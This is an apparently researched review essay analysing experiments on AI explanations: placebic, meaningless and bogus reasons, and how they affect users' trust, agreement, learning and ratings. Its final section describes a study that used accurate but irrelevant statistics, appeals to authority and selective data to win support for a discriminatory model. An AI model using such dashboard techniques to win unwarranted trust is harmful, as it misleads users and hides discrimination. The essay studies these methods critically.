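Pias and colleagues reported how the effect of explanations on agreement varied with people's comfort with technology and two personality traits, one of them neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. They did not report whether explanations changed agreement overall. Each figure below shows how much the effect of an explanation, compared with no explanation, changed for each additional unit of the trait.

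| Trait | Placebic | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with technology | +0.21 | +0.27 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 (not significant) |

People who were less comfortable with technology and people high in neuroticism agreed more with the bare label than with either kind of explanation. The type of message made no difference among people low in neuroticism.

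The placebic column suggests that detail was not what reduced agreement, although the paper's subtitle says that detailed explanations can do so. "Because it looks like a trophy" adds six words and no detail, yet its figures for comfort and neuroticism are almost the same as those for the meaningful explanation. Pias and colleagues suggest that too much information may overwhelm some people, but six words are unlikely to do that. Giving a reason seems to have been enough to produce the effect, as in the nutrition study, but here the effect was negative. Without the placebic arm, readers would naturally have concluded that the detail put people off.

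Shymanski and colleagues cite this study as finding that placebic explanations strongly improved agreement with the classifier. Its reported results show no such improvement.

The results are tentative. Pias and colleagues had predicted that people uncomfortable with technology and people high in neuroticism would prefer the bare label to a meaningful explanation, which makes the results more credible. But they measured comfort with technology using a single question, and the neuroticism results would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six interactions. The meaningful explanations also came from 60 other people, who had described what helped them recognise the blurred objects, so they revealed nothing about a classifier.

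Lower agreement is also not necessarily a drawback. A fifth of the labels were wrong, and anyone who became more doubtful after reading that a trophy was a medal "because it looks like a medal" was right to doubt the label. The analysis did not separate agreement with wrong labels from agreement with correct ones.

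## Chess and Social Security lessons with placebic explanations

The studies of the nutrition app and the blurred pictures measured trust, choices and agreement, but not learning. Shymanski and colleagues tested learning in two experiments published in 2025. In each, people practised an unfamiliar skill with no explanations, placebic ones or informative ones, which the researchers call actionable, and then took a test without help. People did better on the test after actionable explanations than after placebic ones, but their ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly.

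The researchers conclude that people are about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. Their data better support the narrower claim that the ratings were poor at detecting a difference in learning. Neither experiment found that people were more satisfied with a placebic explanation than with none.

### Learning forks and pins

In the earlier experiment, from *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, solved chess puzzles. The puzzles taught forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each puzzle required two correct moves. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles.

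When participants made a wrong move in practice, an agent in a chat box recommended the right one. The no-explanation group saw only the recommendation. The placebic group also saw a message such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. For the same puzzle, the actionable message was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote both sets of messages, and the actionable ones taught chess tactics without describing how any chess program chooses its moves.

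Each solved puzzle earned a score of 1/√(moves × seconds), so both wrong moves and slowness lowered it. Two correct moves in 30 seconds score 0.129, and two correct moves in 48 seconds score 0.102. Those figures happen to match the actionable and placebic averages on the test:

| Arm | Average practice score | Average test score | People taking the test | People left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
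| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 29 | 20 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 31 | 25 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 37 | 25 |

On the test, the actionable arm scored significantly higher than the placebic arm (p = .024), but not significantly higher than the no-explanation arm.

The placebic arm did surprisingly well during practice, beating the no-explanation arm (p = .024), but its performance fell by about a fifth on the test. The researchers suggest that empty explanations gave people confidence in the agent, and so in themselves, without teaching them anything. A more mundane possibility is that the screen directed their attention. Whenever the agent gave an explanation, everything except its latest messages blurred for a moment, which may have drawn people's eyes to the recommended move. That would help during practice but not on the test, which had no recommendations.

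### What the filter removed

To keep only genuine efforts, the researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or included more than ten mistakes. Many people had evidently been clicking at random. But the filter cut the test data from 371 attempts to 208 and left 27 of the 97 test-takers with no attempts.

People can also leave a puzzle unfinished because they tried and could not solve it, and a lesson that works should make this less common. By this measure the lessons made no difference, since 57% of test attempts passed the filter in the no-explanation group and 56% in each of the others. Actionable explanations therefore helped people solve puzzles more quickly and cleanly, but did not help them solve more puzzles.

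The score also rewarded speed, which the participants were not paid for. Each mistake took 20% off the bonus for a test puzzle, but finishing early earned nothing extra. Someone who found both moves in 60 seconds without a mistake would receive the full bonus and a score of 0.091. Someone who made one mistake but finished in 30 seconds would receive only 80% of the bonus but a higher score of 0.105.

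The p-values may also be too low. The 208 attempts came from 70 people, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than attempts by 208 different people would. The paper does not mention any adjustment for this. The chess result is suggestive but would be hard to rely on without the second experiment.

### Choosing when to claim a pension

For the second experiment, Shymanski and colleagues wanted a simpler subject that nearly all participants would know equally little about, so they chose the age at which Americans should file for Social Security retirement benefits. According to the US Social Security Administration, people can start receiving benefits at 62 at a reduced rate, and the monthly amount grows the longer they wait, up to age 70. Waiting is generally better for people who expect to live long, but not for those who expect to die young.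 The decision is harder for couples, because one spouse may be able to claim benefits based on the other's record.

The 189 participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research subjects, with 63 in each arm. They saw the ages, lifespans and basic benefit amounts of invented people, and chose filing ages that would bring in the most money over a lifetime. An online calculator supplied the right answers. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages and how far off they had been. Two of the arms also got an explanation, again written by the researchers. These are shortened examples:

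| Scenario | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Single person, best age 70 | Filing at 70 brings this person the most in the long run. | This person has a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. |
| Couple, best age 62 for both | The best ages bring the couple the most over their lifetimes. Benefit amount, age and lifespan together determine them. | Both have short lifespans and should file earlier to get more years of payments. |
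| Couple, best ages 67 and 70 | The ages depend on the factors provided. Filing at 67 and 70 gives this couple the best payout. | Both have long lifespans and should file later. But the spouse with the lower benefit will get spousal benefits, which stop growing at 67, and should file then. |

These placebic texts added less information than the one in the nutrition app, because the best ages were already on the screen, while the app's promise about the salad gave people information they needed. The full placebic texts were roughly as long as the actionable ones and sometimes longer, so extra length cannot have given the actionable arm an advantage.

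The test had ten more scenarios, with 18 filing ages to choose and no explanations. The error is the average distance in years from the best age:

| Arm | Practice error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

Participants in the actionable arm made smaller errors than those in the placebic arm (p = .0025). The content effect of 0.53 years is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial for a lesson of a few minutes. Participants were still far from expert. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 66 would never be more than four years off.

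People learned nothing detectable from the placebic explanations. Those who received them did slightly worse than those who received no explanation, and an equivalence test indicated that the difference was within half a year (p = .036).

### Was an explanation better than the answer alone?

A designer deciding whether to add explanations at all would want to compare actionable explanations with no explanation. Actionable explanations reduced the error by 0.35 years, but this was not statistically significant (p = .073). About a third of the gap between actionable and placebic explanations comes from participants doing worse with placebic explanations than with none.

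The results differ slightly when measured by bonus payments. Participants lost a quarter of the bonus for each year of error, so an answer four or more years off earned nothing. On this measure, the actionable arm beat both the placebic arm (p = .0075) and the no-explanation arm (p = .036). The bonus doesn't distinguish a four-year miss from an eight-year miss, so the difference may mean that actionable explanations produced more near-correct answers but did less to reduce the largest errors. Both measures come from the same choices, though, and p-values of .073 and .036 are not far apart, so the benefit over no explanation is likely but unproven.

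The benefit was modest partly because participants in the no-explanation arm also had examples to learn from. People who see a long lifespan next to the answer 70, and a short one next to 62, can work out the main rule for themselves.

Most of the gap between the actionable and placebic arms was also there in practice, where it was 0.41 years, and it grew by only 0.12 years on the test. Explanations began after the first practice scenario, so the actionable arm could have learned the rule early and applied it for the rest of the session. The groups might also have differed from the start. A short test before the lesson would have helped separate these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one. The chess study offers some reassurance, because its actionable arm had no lead over the placebic arm in practice and gained one on the test.

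### How people rated the lessons

In both experiments, participants rated nine survey statements on seven-point scales after the test. The ratings measured satisfaction with the practice section, satisfaction with the agent, and explanatory power, meaning how much people thought the explanations had helped.

None of the three differed significantly between arms in the chess study (p = .50, .85 and .21). The averages even went in the opposite direction from what was expected. The no-explanation arm was apparently the most satisfied, and the actionable arm gave the lowest ratings for explanatory power. The researchers think people may have found the explanations annoying because the blurring interrupted them. With 32 people in the placebic arm and 35 in the actionable arm, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

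The Social Security study was larger and included equivalence tests with a margin of half a point:

| Measure | Lead of actionable over placebic, in standard deviations | p for a difference | p for equivalence | Correlation with the person's own test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | 0.23 | .45 | .253 | −0.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.04 | .84 | .048 | −0.07 |
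| Explanatory power | 0.30 | .09 | .416 | −0.32 |

Only the middle row supports the claim that people were equally satisfied, and its result would not remain significant after correcting for three such tests. That row is based on three statements. Two were "I enjoyed the AI agent" and a similar one about enjoying the collaboration, and only the third mentioned explanations. People evidently enjoyed the agent about equally whichever explanations it gave, which is believable but is weak evidence of what they thought of the explanations.

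Explanatory power is the measure most closely tied to the explanations' content. It uses statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better". Actionable explanations scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on this measure. The difference was not significant, but an experiment with 63 people per arm would miss a true difference of that size more than half the time. Participants may well have had some sense that the actionable explanations were more useful.

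Shymanski and colleagues expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than none in both experiments. In the Social Security study, however, people who received placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than those who received none (p = .61). The lack of a presence effect is harder to reconcile with the idea that any explanation will please people. The researchers suggest that other parts of the design may already have been satisfying enough. They reported no equivalence test for this comparison, so a small presence effect remains possible.

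The nutrition app produced a large presence effect on self-reported trust, but its users never found out whether its advice was good. The Social Security participants saw their error on every choice, and on the test they also saw the money they had earned, before they rated anything.

### Ratings that follow the score

People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings. Differences in test error accounted for about 15% of the variation in satisfaction with practice (a correlation of −0.39) and about 10% of the variation in explanatory power. Part of this link comes from the wording of the questions. One statement read "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and someone who had just earned a good bonus had an obvious reason to agree.

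This link can explain why the ratings differed so little between the actionable and placebic arms. Suppose people judged the practice section partly by their own results and ignored the explanations. The actionable arm scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on the test, so with a correlation of 0.39, its satisfaction should be about 0.6 × 0.39, or 0.23, standard deviations higher. The study found that same difference. The exact match is partly luck in a sample this small, but it shows that a real benefit can raise ratings much less than it raises test scores.

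Shymanski and colleagues conclude that ratings depend on how well people perform, regardless of the explanations they receive. This is slightly overstated, because the explanations affected performance. The correlation also doesn't establish that doing well caused the high ratings, since people who took the task seriously may have both learned more and enjoyed it more.

Education researchers have found links of similar strength between learning and the ratings students give their teachers. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviews meta-analyses of courses in which several instructors taught parallel sections and students took a common final exam or similar test. The average correlation between the ratings and the students' results ranged from 0.13 to 0.43 across the meta-analyses, so ratings accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in how much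 students learned.

### Asking before the test

If seeing their results shaped people's ratings, asking them earlier might produce different ratings. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) did so in *Turning Errors into Successes*, a preregistered experiment with 400 adults learning to write equations for fencing problems. After each practice problem, one group saw only the correct equation and whether their own answer was right. Two groups also saw an explanation written by a language model, either a general one or one that also addressed their particular mistake. In a fourth group, a language model led people towards the answer with questions.

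Everyone rated the feedback before taking the final test. The three groups that received some form of explanation rated the feedback as more helpful than the group that saw only correct answers did, by 0.45 standard deviations. They also agreed more strongly that the instruction had prepared them well, by 0.33 standard deviations. But they did not do reliably better on the test (p = .094 on the questions closest to the practice problems).

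Those figures include the tutoring group, which gave the highest ratings and also learned more than the two groups that only read explanations. Without that group, the written explanations were ahead of the bare answer by roughly a third of a standard deviation in perceived helpfulness, but by only about a tenth on the closest test questions.

These explanations were informative, so the result is not direct evidence about placebic ones. It does show that including explanations in a lesson can raise ratings, an effect Shymanski and colleagues expected but did not find. Both studies used almost the same statement about being well prepared, but Asher and colleagues presented it before the test, when people had only the lesson to go on, and Shymanski and colleagues presented it afterwards. The timing may explain the different results, although the subjects and the explanations also differed,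 and no experiment has varied the timing alone.

### What a study with only ratings would miss

If Shymanski and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have found no sign in the chess study that explanations made any difference, and only one borderline case of equivalence and several inconclusive results in the Social Security study. A designer reading either study could reasonably have dropped the actionable explanations, even though they were useful, because they take work to write and users did not seem to value them. The usual warning about ratings is the opposite, that they make useless explanations look good.

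A larger sample would help, but small differences require many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, like the one in test error, a study needs about 44 people per arm. For a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, like the one in satisfaction with practice, it needs about 300 per arm.

Ratings also partly reflect how the task went, and adding more participants would not fix that. If one team tests its explanations on easy scenarios and another on hard ones, the first team's explanations will probably get better ratings even if the texts are identical. Asking for ratings before people see their results avoids this, but people then judge by how helpful the lesson felt, and in the fencing experiment that feeling was a poor guide to what participants had learned.

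People may also be unable to tell how much they have understood. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines on a chart. A heatmap was meant to highlight the part of each line that determined the classification. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 more predictions without feedback and then rated the explanations.

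Participants who saw heatmaps with fully correct highlighting predicted 69% of the classifications, compared with 53% at the lowest level of correctness. Guessing would give 50%. Yet 37% of participants at the lowest level agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlighting.

Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with correct highlighting, at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues did not plan this analysis, and each group had only about 50 people. If the pattern holds, ratings are least informative when the explanations are inaccurate, which is when designers most need a warning.

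## Meaningless and mismatched explanations that users did not accept

The nutrition app's placebic messages raised trust, but in some other experiments, nonsensical explanations lowered people's opinion of an AI system or had no clear effect. This may be because people accept an empty explanation unless they can see that it doesn't fit, in which case it lowers their trust.

One of the five sets of experiments considered here, on image classification, fits the account well. The largest single experiment, on job applicants, goes against it, because people stayed closer to wrong scores when a chart gave reasons for them that the applicants' CVs contradicted. The other three sets are weaker tests. None of the five used strictly empty explanations, so they mostly show how people react to explanations that are wrong or hard to check.

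### A classifier that looked at the grass

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each labelled by a simulated classifier. The labels were 95% correct for some students and 70% correct for the others.

Some students saw only the labels. The rest also saw red boxes around the areas that had supposedly determined each label. The boxes marked eyes, ears, snouts and paws in one version, and the background or nondescript patches of fur in the other. The researchers drew both sets by hand, and 14 other people confirmed that only the first set helped to tell the animals apart.

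The students then looked at 50 new pictures without labels or boxes and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected fewer correct answers than those who had seen meaningful boxes (p < .01) or no boxes (p < .001). The students who had seen meaningless boxes also gave lower estimates than those who had seen no boxes when asked directly for the system's accuracy (p < .05). Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not give higher estimates than those who had seen none.

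If the meaningless boxes count as the placebic arm, the presence effect was negative, and the content effect only returned people's estimates to the level seen with no explanation. Comparing only the two kinds of boxes would have made the meaningful ones look beneficial.

The students could see how often the system was right, because anyone can tell a cat from a dog. It was right equally often with every kind of box, but they still marked it down for its boxes. This may have been reasonable, because the boxes were relevant to how the system would handle new pictures. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may do well on 40 pictures and then fail on a dog on a sofa. Nourani and colleagues point out that such boxes could be faithful to a model that really does use the background. In that case, the boxes would reveal a flaw in the model.

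The experiment measured perceived accuracy, which the researchers treat as an indicator of trust, but participants did not have to decide whether to follow the system. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) measured both stated trust and behaviour. It compared truthful explanations, random explanations and no explanations for classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

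Whether explanations were truthful or random had a detectable effect on stated trust only for the 76% classifier, where random explanations lowered trust and truthful ones did not. For the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered stated trust by similar amounts, yet people followed its predictions more often with truthful explanations than with random ones or none. For the 3% classifier, explanations made no detectable difference. Explanations did not raise stated trust above the level with no explanation for any of the three classifiers.

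### Invented reasons for Eurovision predictions

The experiment for which Spillner and colleagues coined the term "bogus explanations" is easy to mistake for another case of users rejecting explanations. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, using its lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw a supposed AI's predictions, half of which were right, and could change their answers.

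Half the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw reasons written by ChatGPT, which had been told that a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had influenced the prediction most. For an Austrian song, ChatGPT wrote that a line suggested determination and that the upbeat tempo would appeal to a wide audience.

Seven of the 40 people who saw reasons switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact p ≈ .59). On average, people in both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so bad reasons could not have lowered the rate by much. The group that saw reasons also had less cause to switch, because they had spent longer on their own answers before seeing any AI predictions and had got more of them right (70% against 63%).

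Their stated opinions were mixed. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, which was scored from −2 to +2. Median trust was slightly higher with the invented reasons (−0.22) than without them (−0.55), but people who saw the reasons were more doubtful that the AI could predict the next winner. Of the 23 who commented on whether the reasons were plausible, only two called them implausible.

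Participants knew that the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics to work with, yet some of the reasons mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch, but nobody pointed it out. Participants apparently missed it, so the study is a poor test of what happens when people see that an explanation does not fit.

The low rate of switching may also come from asking people to commit to an answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same* that earlier studies differ in whether they do this and in how they measure trust. Results from studies with and without a first answer may not be comparable.

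### Whether people read the explanation at all

In a later experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, and analysed the answers of 283 participants. In the second round, one of the AI's explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

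These people were about as accurate as people tested in a lab, so they were not simply clicking through. On the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, which gave them little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

Disagreement with the AI made people take longer, but they were still poor at telling good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Among people with no AI experience who received a written explanation, these rates were 77% and 73%.

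The format of the explanation also seemed to matter. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch than no explanation did, but highlighting the same kind of information in the data table had no clear effect. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the text and bar chart groups used a newer version of the AI than the other two groups, so format was not the only difference.

### Random predictions about stroke, rain and water

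Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, studied tasks where people cannot easily tell whether an answer is right. This is different from difficulty. A maze may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

The 162 participants predicted whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. The researchers left out cases with obvious answers. After making a prediction, participants saw the prediction of a system called SAL3, which in fact chose at random and was right in half of the selected cases.

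One group also saw explanations. A typical one was that 86% of people in the records with similar values had a low risk of stroke. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program instead listed some of the case's own values, such as the day's wind speed, with the claim that different values would have changed the prediction. The percentages came from real records, but the explanations left out how many similar cases there were, and none of this had affected SAL3's choice.

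When participants had disagreed with SAL3, those who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). They also had higher odds of reporting more trust in it (2.68, interval 1.36 to 5.31). People who had been fairly confident in their own answer seemed the most affected. They switched in over half of cases with an explanation and in under a quarter without one, but the overall test found no significant link between confidence and the effect of explanations.

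The result fits the first half of the account, since participants could see nothing wrong and were persuaded. But the explanation was not empty, because anyone who believes its figure of 86% of similar people has a good reason to predict a low risk. The study had no placebic arm, so the effect of this apparent evidence cannot be separated from the effect of seeing any explanation. It also had no easily checked task for comparison, so it does not show that being unable to check made people easier to persuade.

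Sadeghi and colleagues propose that explanations have little influence on trust when people can easily check the answers, because people then judge the system by its performance. The cat and dog experiment fits this view poorly, because the meaningless boxes lowered people's estimates even though the answers were very easy to check. An account of when bad explanations fail needs to consider separately whether people can check the answer and whether they can check the explanation.

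### Charts that contradicted the CV

The hardest case for the account to explain is in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 218 people rated how suitable six applicants were for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0% to 100%. Each applicant came with a CV and a score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

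Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had supposedly raised or lowered the score. For the wrong scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards so that they contradicted the CV. One applicant had an above-average grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both as weaknesses. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV and realise that the score was wrong.

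People noticed something wrong with the low scores. They found them less expected than the accurate ones, reported less trust in the algorithm and gave ratings further from its scores. But people who saw a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = .003), by about a third of a standard deviation based on the reported correlation. Charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate.

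The charts had no clear effect on stated trust, perceived competence or how unexpected the scores seemed. But they made people feel they understood the algorithm better, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58. A designer who asked only about trust would have missed the harm, and one who asked about understanding would have judged the charts a success.

This finding needs some caution. The analysis behind it was exploratory, although the researchers had mentioned in their preregistration that explanations might simply convince people. They also report p < .001 for the interaction between charts and accuracy, but their F(1, 216) = 7.40 gives a p-value of about .007, which is still reasonably strong evidence.

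It is less certain that people saw the charts as contradicting the CVs. They were asked about their expectations of the score, but not whether the chart fitted the CV. Someone might take a negative bar for fluent English to mean that most other applicants speak better English, or that this employer has very high standards. The chart could then make a surprisingly low score seem more reasonable, whereas it would look absurd to someone who took the bar to mean that English is bad for an applicant. Feature attributions are especially open to different readings because each bar shows a change from a baseline that the reader may not know.

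### Letting people look in the folder

In *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* (2022), Göbel, Niessen and colleagues from the universities of Erlangen-Nuremberg and Bamberg tested whether people need to be able to verify an explanation before they trust it. They ran three experiments with an assistant that recommends files to delete.

Participants archived student theses in a digital library. The assistant suggested deleting a file twelve times and gave a reason for six of these suggestions, such as that the file was a duplicate. In the first experiment, participants could not check the reasons. In the other two, they could open the folder to check, and the reasons were always true. After each suggestion, participants rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they felt relying on the assistant, among other things.

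The acceptance rates below are calculated from the reported averages and correlations.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 33 | 73 |
| Could open the folder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggestions accepted without a reason | 8% | 66% | 60% |
| Suggestions accepted with a reason | 64% | 74% | 76% |
| Effect of a reason on trust | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.23 |

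In the first experiment, a reason that people could not verify had a very large effect on their behavior but no detectable effect on their trust in the assistant. In the third, a reason they could verify had a positive effect on both. The effects on trust in these two experiments differ by 0.25 points, about three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The second experiment was too small to support firm conclusions.

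However, Göbel and colleagues did not randomly assign people to versions with or without access to the folder. The experiments had different participants and partly different reasons. In the first, for example, some files were supposedly at the wrong university, a reason not used in the third. The results suggest that people trust an explanation more when they can verify it, but a single experiment that varied only access to the folder would be much better evidence.

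Access to the folder may have mattered more than the reasons. People accepted most unexplained suggestions when they had access, but rejected nearly all of them when they didn't. Trust fell by roughly 0.7 points over the twelve suggestions in the first experiment, but rose by about 0.8 in the third. Both changes are about three times the effect of giving a reason in the third experiment. By the end of that experiment, people accepted suggestions about as often without a reason as with one.

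Explanations also partly replaced checking in the third experiment, where people opened the folder less often when the assistant gave a reason. This was harmless because every reason was true, but people might have given the same trust to a false claim that a file was a duplicate. None of the three experiments included such a claim.

### Where the account fails

The table compares the account's predictions with the results. For the file-deletion studies, the results come from the first experiment, where people could not check the reasons.

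| Study | Mismatch a reader could see | Predicted effect | Opinion of the system | Following its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues | Boxes on grass or plain fur | Less trust | Lower perceived accuracy | Not measured |
| Spillner and colleagues | Claims about music the AI had not heard | Less trust | Mixed | No clear difference |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | None | Explanation passes | More trust | More often |
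| Hunsicker and colleagues | Good grades shown as a weakness | Less trust | No clear difference | Closer to wrong scores |
| Göbel and colleagues | None | Explanation passes | No clear difference | Much more often |

A defender of the account could argue that a mismatch reduces trust only if people notice it. That would reconcile the Eurovision result, and possibly the CV result, with the account. But a study would need to measure noticing separately, because otherwise any failure of the account could be put down to inattention. Researchers could ask people to mark the part of an explanation that seems wrong, then compare those who find the mismatch with those who don't. Asking would make people read more carefully, so some participants should make their decisions without being asked.

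The account also does not easily explain why some placebic explanations failed even though nothing visibly contradicted them. Placebic reasons did not help AI systems that had learned their own rules or AI moderators of news comments, and the mathematics site's placebic message did not clearly raise trust.

Placebic explanations also rarely make a claim that anything could contradict. The farming app's placebic message, for example, would fit any sowing date. The second half of the account therefore applies mainly to explanations with content, such as the boxes and bar charts.

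The blurred-picture experiment came closest to an exception, because some of its placebic messages supported visibly wrong labels. But the analysis pooled results for wrong and correct labels, so it does not show whether an empty reason hurts more when the label is visibly wrong.

A direct test would need four groups of farmers. Two would get the recommendation with the placebic message, and two would get it without. In each pair, one group would also get a soil thermometer and a table of germination temperatures. The account predicts that the message will raise trust in bad advice less, or even lower it, among farmers who can check the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the message's effect on farmers with these tools and its effect on those without, the study would need about 125 farmers per group, or 500 in all. None of the experiments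 described here was that large.

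## Accurate but irrelevant statistics on a discriminatory model's dashboard

The bar charts in the job-applicant experiment contradicted the CVs beside them, but a display can also mislead when every figure on it is correct. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that discriminates by race and sex and showed its predictions alongside accurate statistics that did not reveal the discrimination. People who saw the most statistics agreed with the model more often than the others did, and trusted it more than people who saw the fewest.

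### A model with one rule

The model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of grades, test scores or anything else. Correll and colleagues based the scenario on the controversial use of algorithms to set students' grades in the International Baccalaureate and British A-levels.

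The data cover about 20,000 candidates and come from a study that followed students who started law school in 1991. *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) explains that the Law School Admission Council began the study because of rumours that very few examinees of colour passed the bar exam. In fact, 77.6% of Black examinees eventually passed, compared with 94.8% of all examinees. Men and women passed at almost the same rate. Law school grades and admission test scores were the strongest predictors of passing.

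The model therefore ignores the two best predictors, uses sex, which predicts almost nothing, and fails a group whose members mostly passed.

### What 93.7% accuracy leaves out

The model is still right about 93.7% of candidates. The table shows roughly how this works out for 2,000 candidates. It assumes that Black men passed at 77.6%, the rate Wightman reports for Black examinees of both sexes, which means about 40 of the 2,000 must be Black men.

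| | Passed the exam | Failed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a pass | 1,865 | 95 |
| Model predicts a fail | 31 | 9 |

The model is right about 1,874 people (1,865 who passed and 9 who failed), or 93.7%. But it identifies only 9 of the 104 who failed, and 31 of its 40 predictions of failure are wrong. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right for 1,896 people, or 94.8%, so the discriminatory rule makes the model less accurate than having no rule.

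A reader who does not know that nearly everyone passes cannot tell that 93.7% accuracy is slightly worse than guessing that everyone will pass. The same figure would be an excellent mark on a school test, or a great achievement in predicting an outcome with even odds.

Overall accuracy also hides errors that fall on a small group. Black men make up about 2% of these candidates, so a rule that got every one of them wrong would lower accuracy by at most about two percentage points. In Wightman's full data, a model that predicted that every Black examinee would fail and everyone else would pass would still have been right 91.5% of the time.

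The dashboards included a version of the table above, called a confusion matrix. This kind of table can show that predictions of failure are usually wrong, but readers need a separate table for each group to see the discrimination.

### Three displays and four techniques

Correll and colleagues recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to one of three displays. Each display kept everything from the previous one and added more:

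| Display | People | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28 | Where the model came from, the candidate's profile and the model's prediction |
| Accuracy | 27 | The same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy |
| Full | 28 | The same, plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates |

Participants looked at eight candidates in random order and judged whether each would pass. They then rated the model and the explanations, and commented on the model's performance and fairness in their own words.

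The displays used four techniques for misleading people with correct data. One was to include far more detail in the full display than anyone needs to understand a yes-or-no prediction. Correll calls this kind of display a "novocaine chart" because it numbs people into accepting that they will never fully understand the data.

Another technique was to appeal to authority. The display named the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model, described a single if-then rule as an "AI system", and showed the size of the dataset and the accuracy score.

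Correll and colleagues also chose the statistics selectively. They left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the rule immediately. For the three similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which would have put a "fail" beside every Black man among them, including those who had passed.

Finally, the displays encouraged what researchers call folk algorithms, people's own, often mistaken ideas of how a system works. Listing every feature in the data suggested that the model used them all. Someone who sees a low class rank beside a predicted failure can easily conclude that the rank led to the prediction.

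The experiment did not test the techniques separately. For example, all three displays named the university, so the results cannot show whether the name had any effect.

### More agreement, trust and satisfaction

The full display produced higher scores on all four main measures:

| Measure | Full display | Comparison | p for any difference between displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (basic and accuracy combined) | .0025 |
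| Share of errors made by following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% (basic and accuracy combined) | .008 |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (basic only) | .012 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (basic and accuracy combined) | .001 |

The difference in agreement is about one more candidate in eight. Judging from the reported test statistic, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 20 percentage points. The differences in agreement, trust and satisfaction are all large, at around 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations, but a repeat of such a small study would probably find smaller differences.

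Correll and colleagues predicted that the accuracy display would also outperform the basic one, but the evidence is weak. Its average trust score was 20.1, which did not differ significantly from the score for either of the other displays. In the paper's discussion, they credit the added information in both larger displays with raising agreement and trust, but the tests support this only for the full display.

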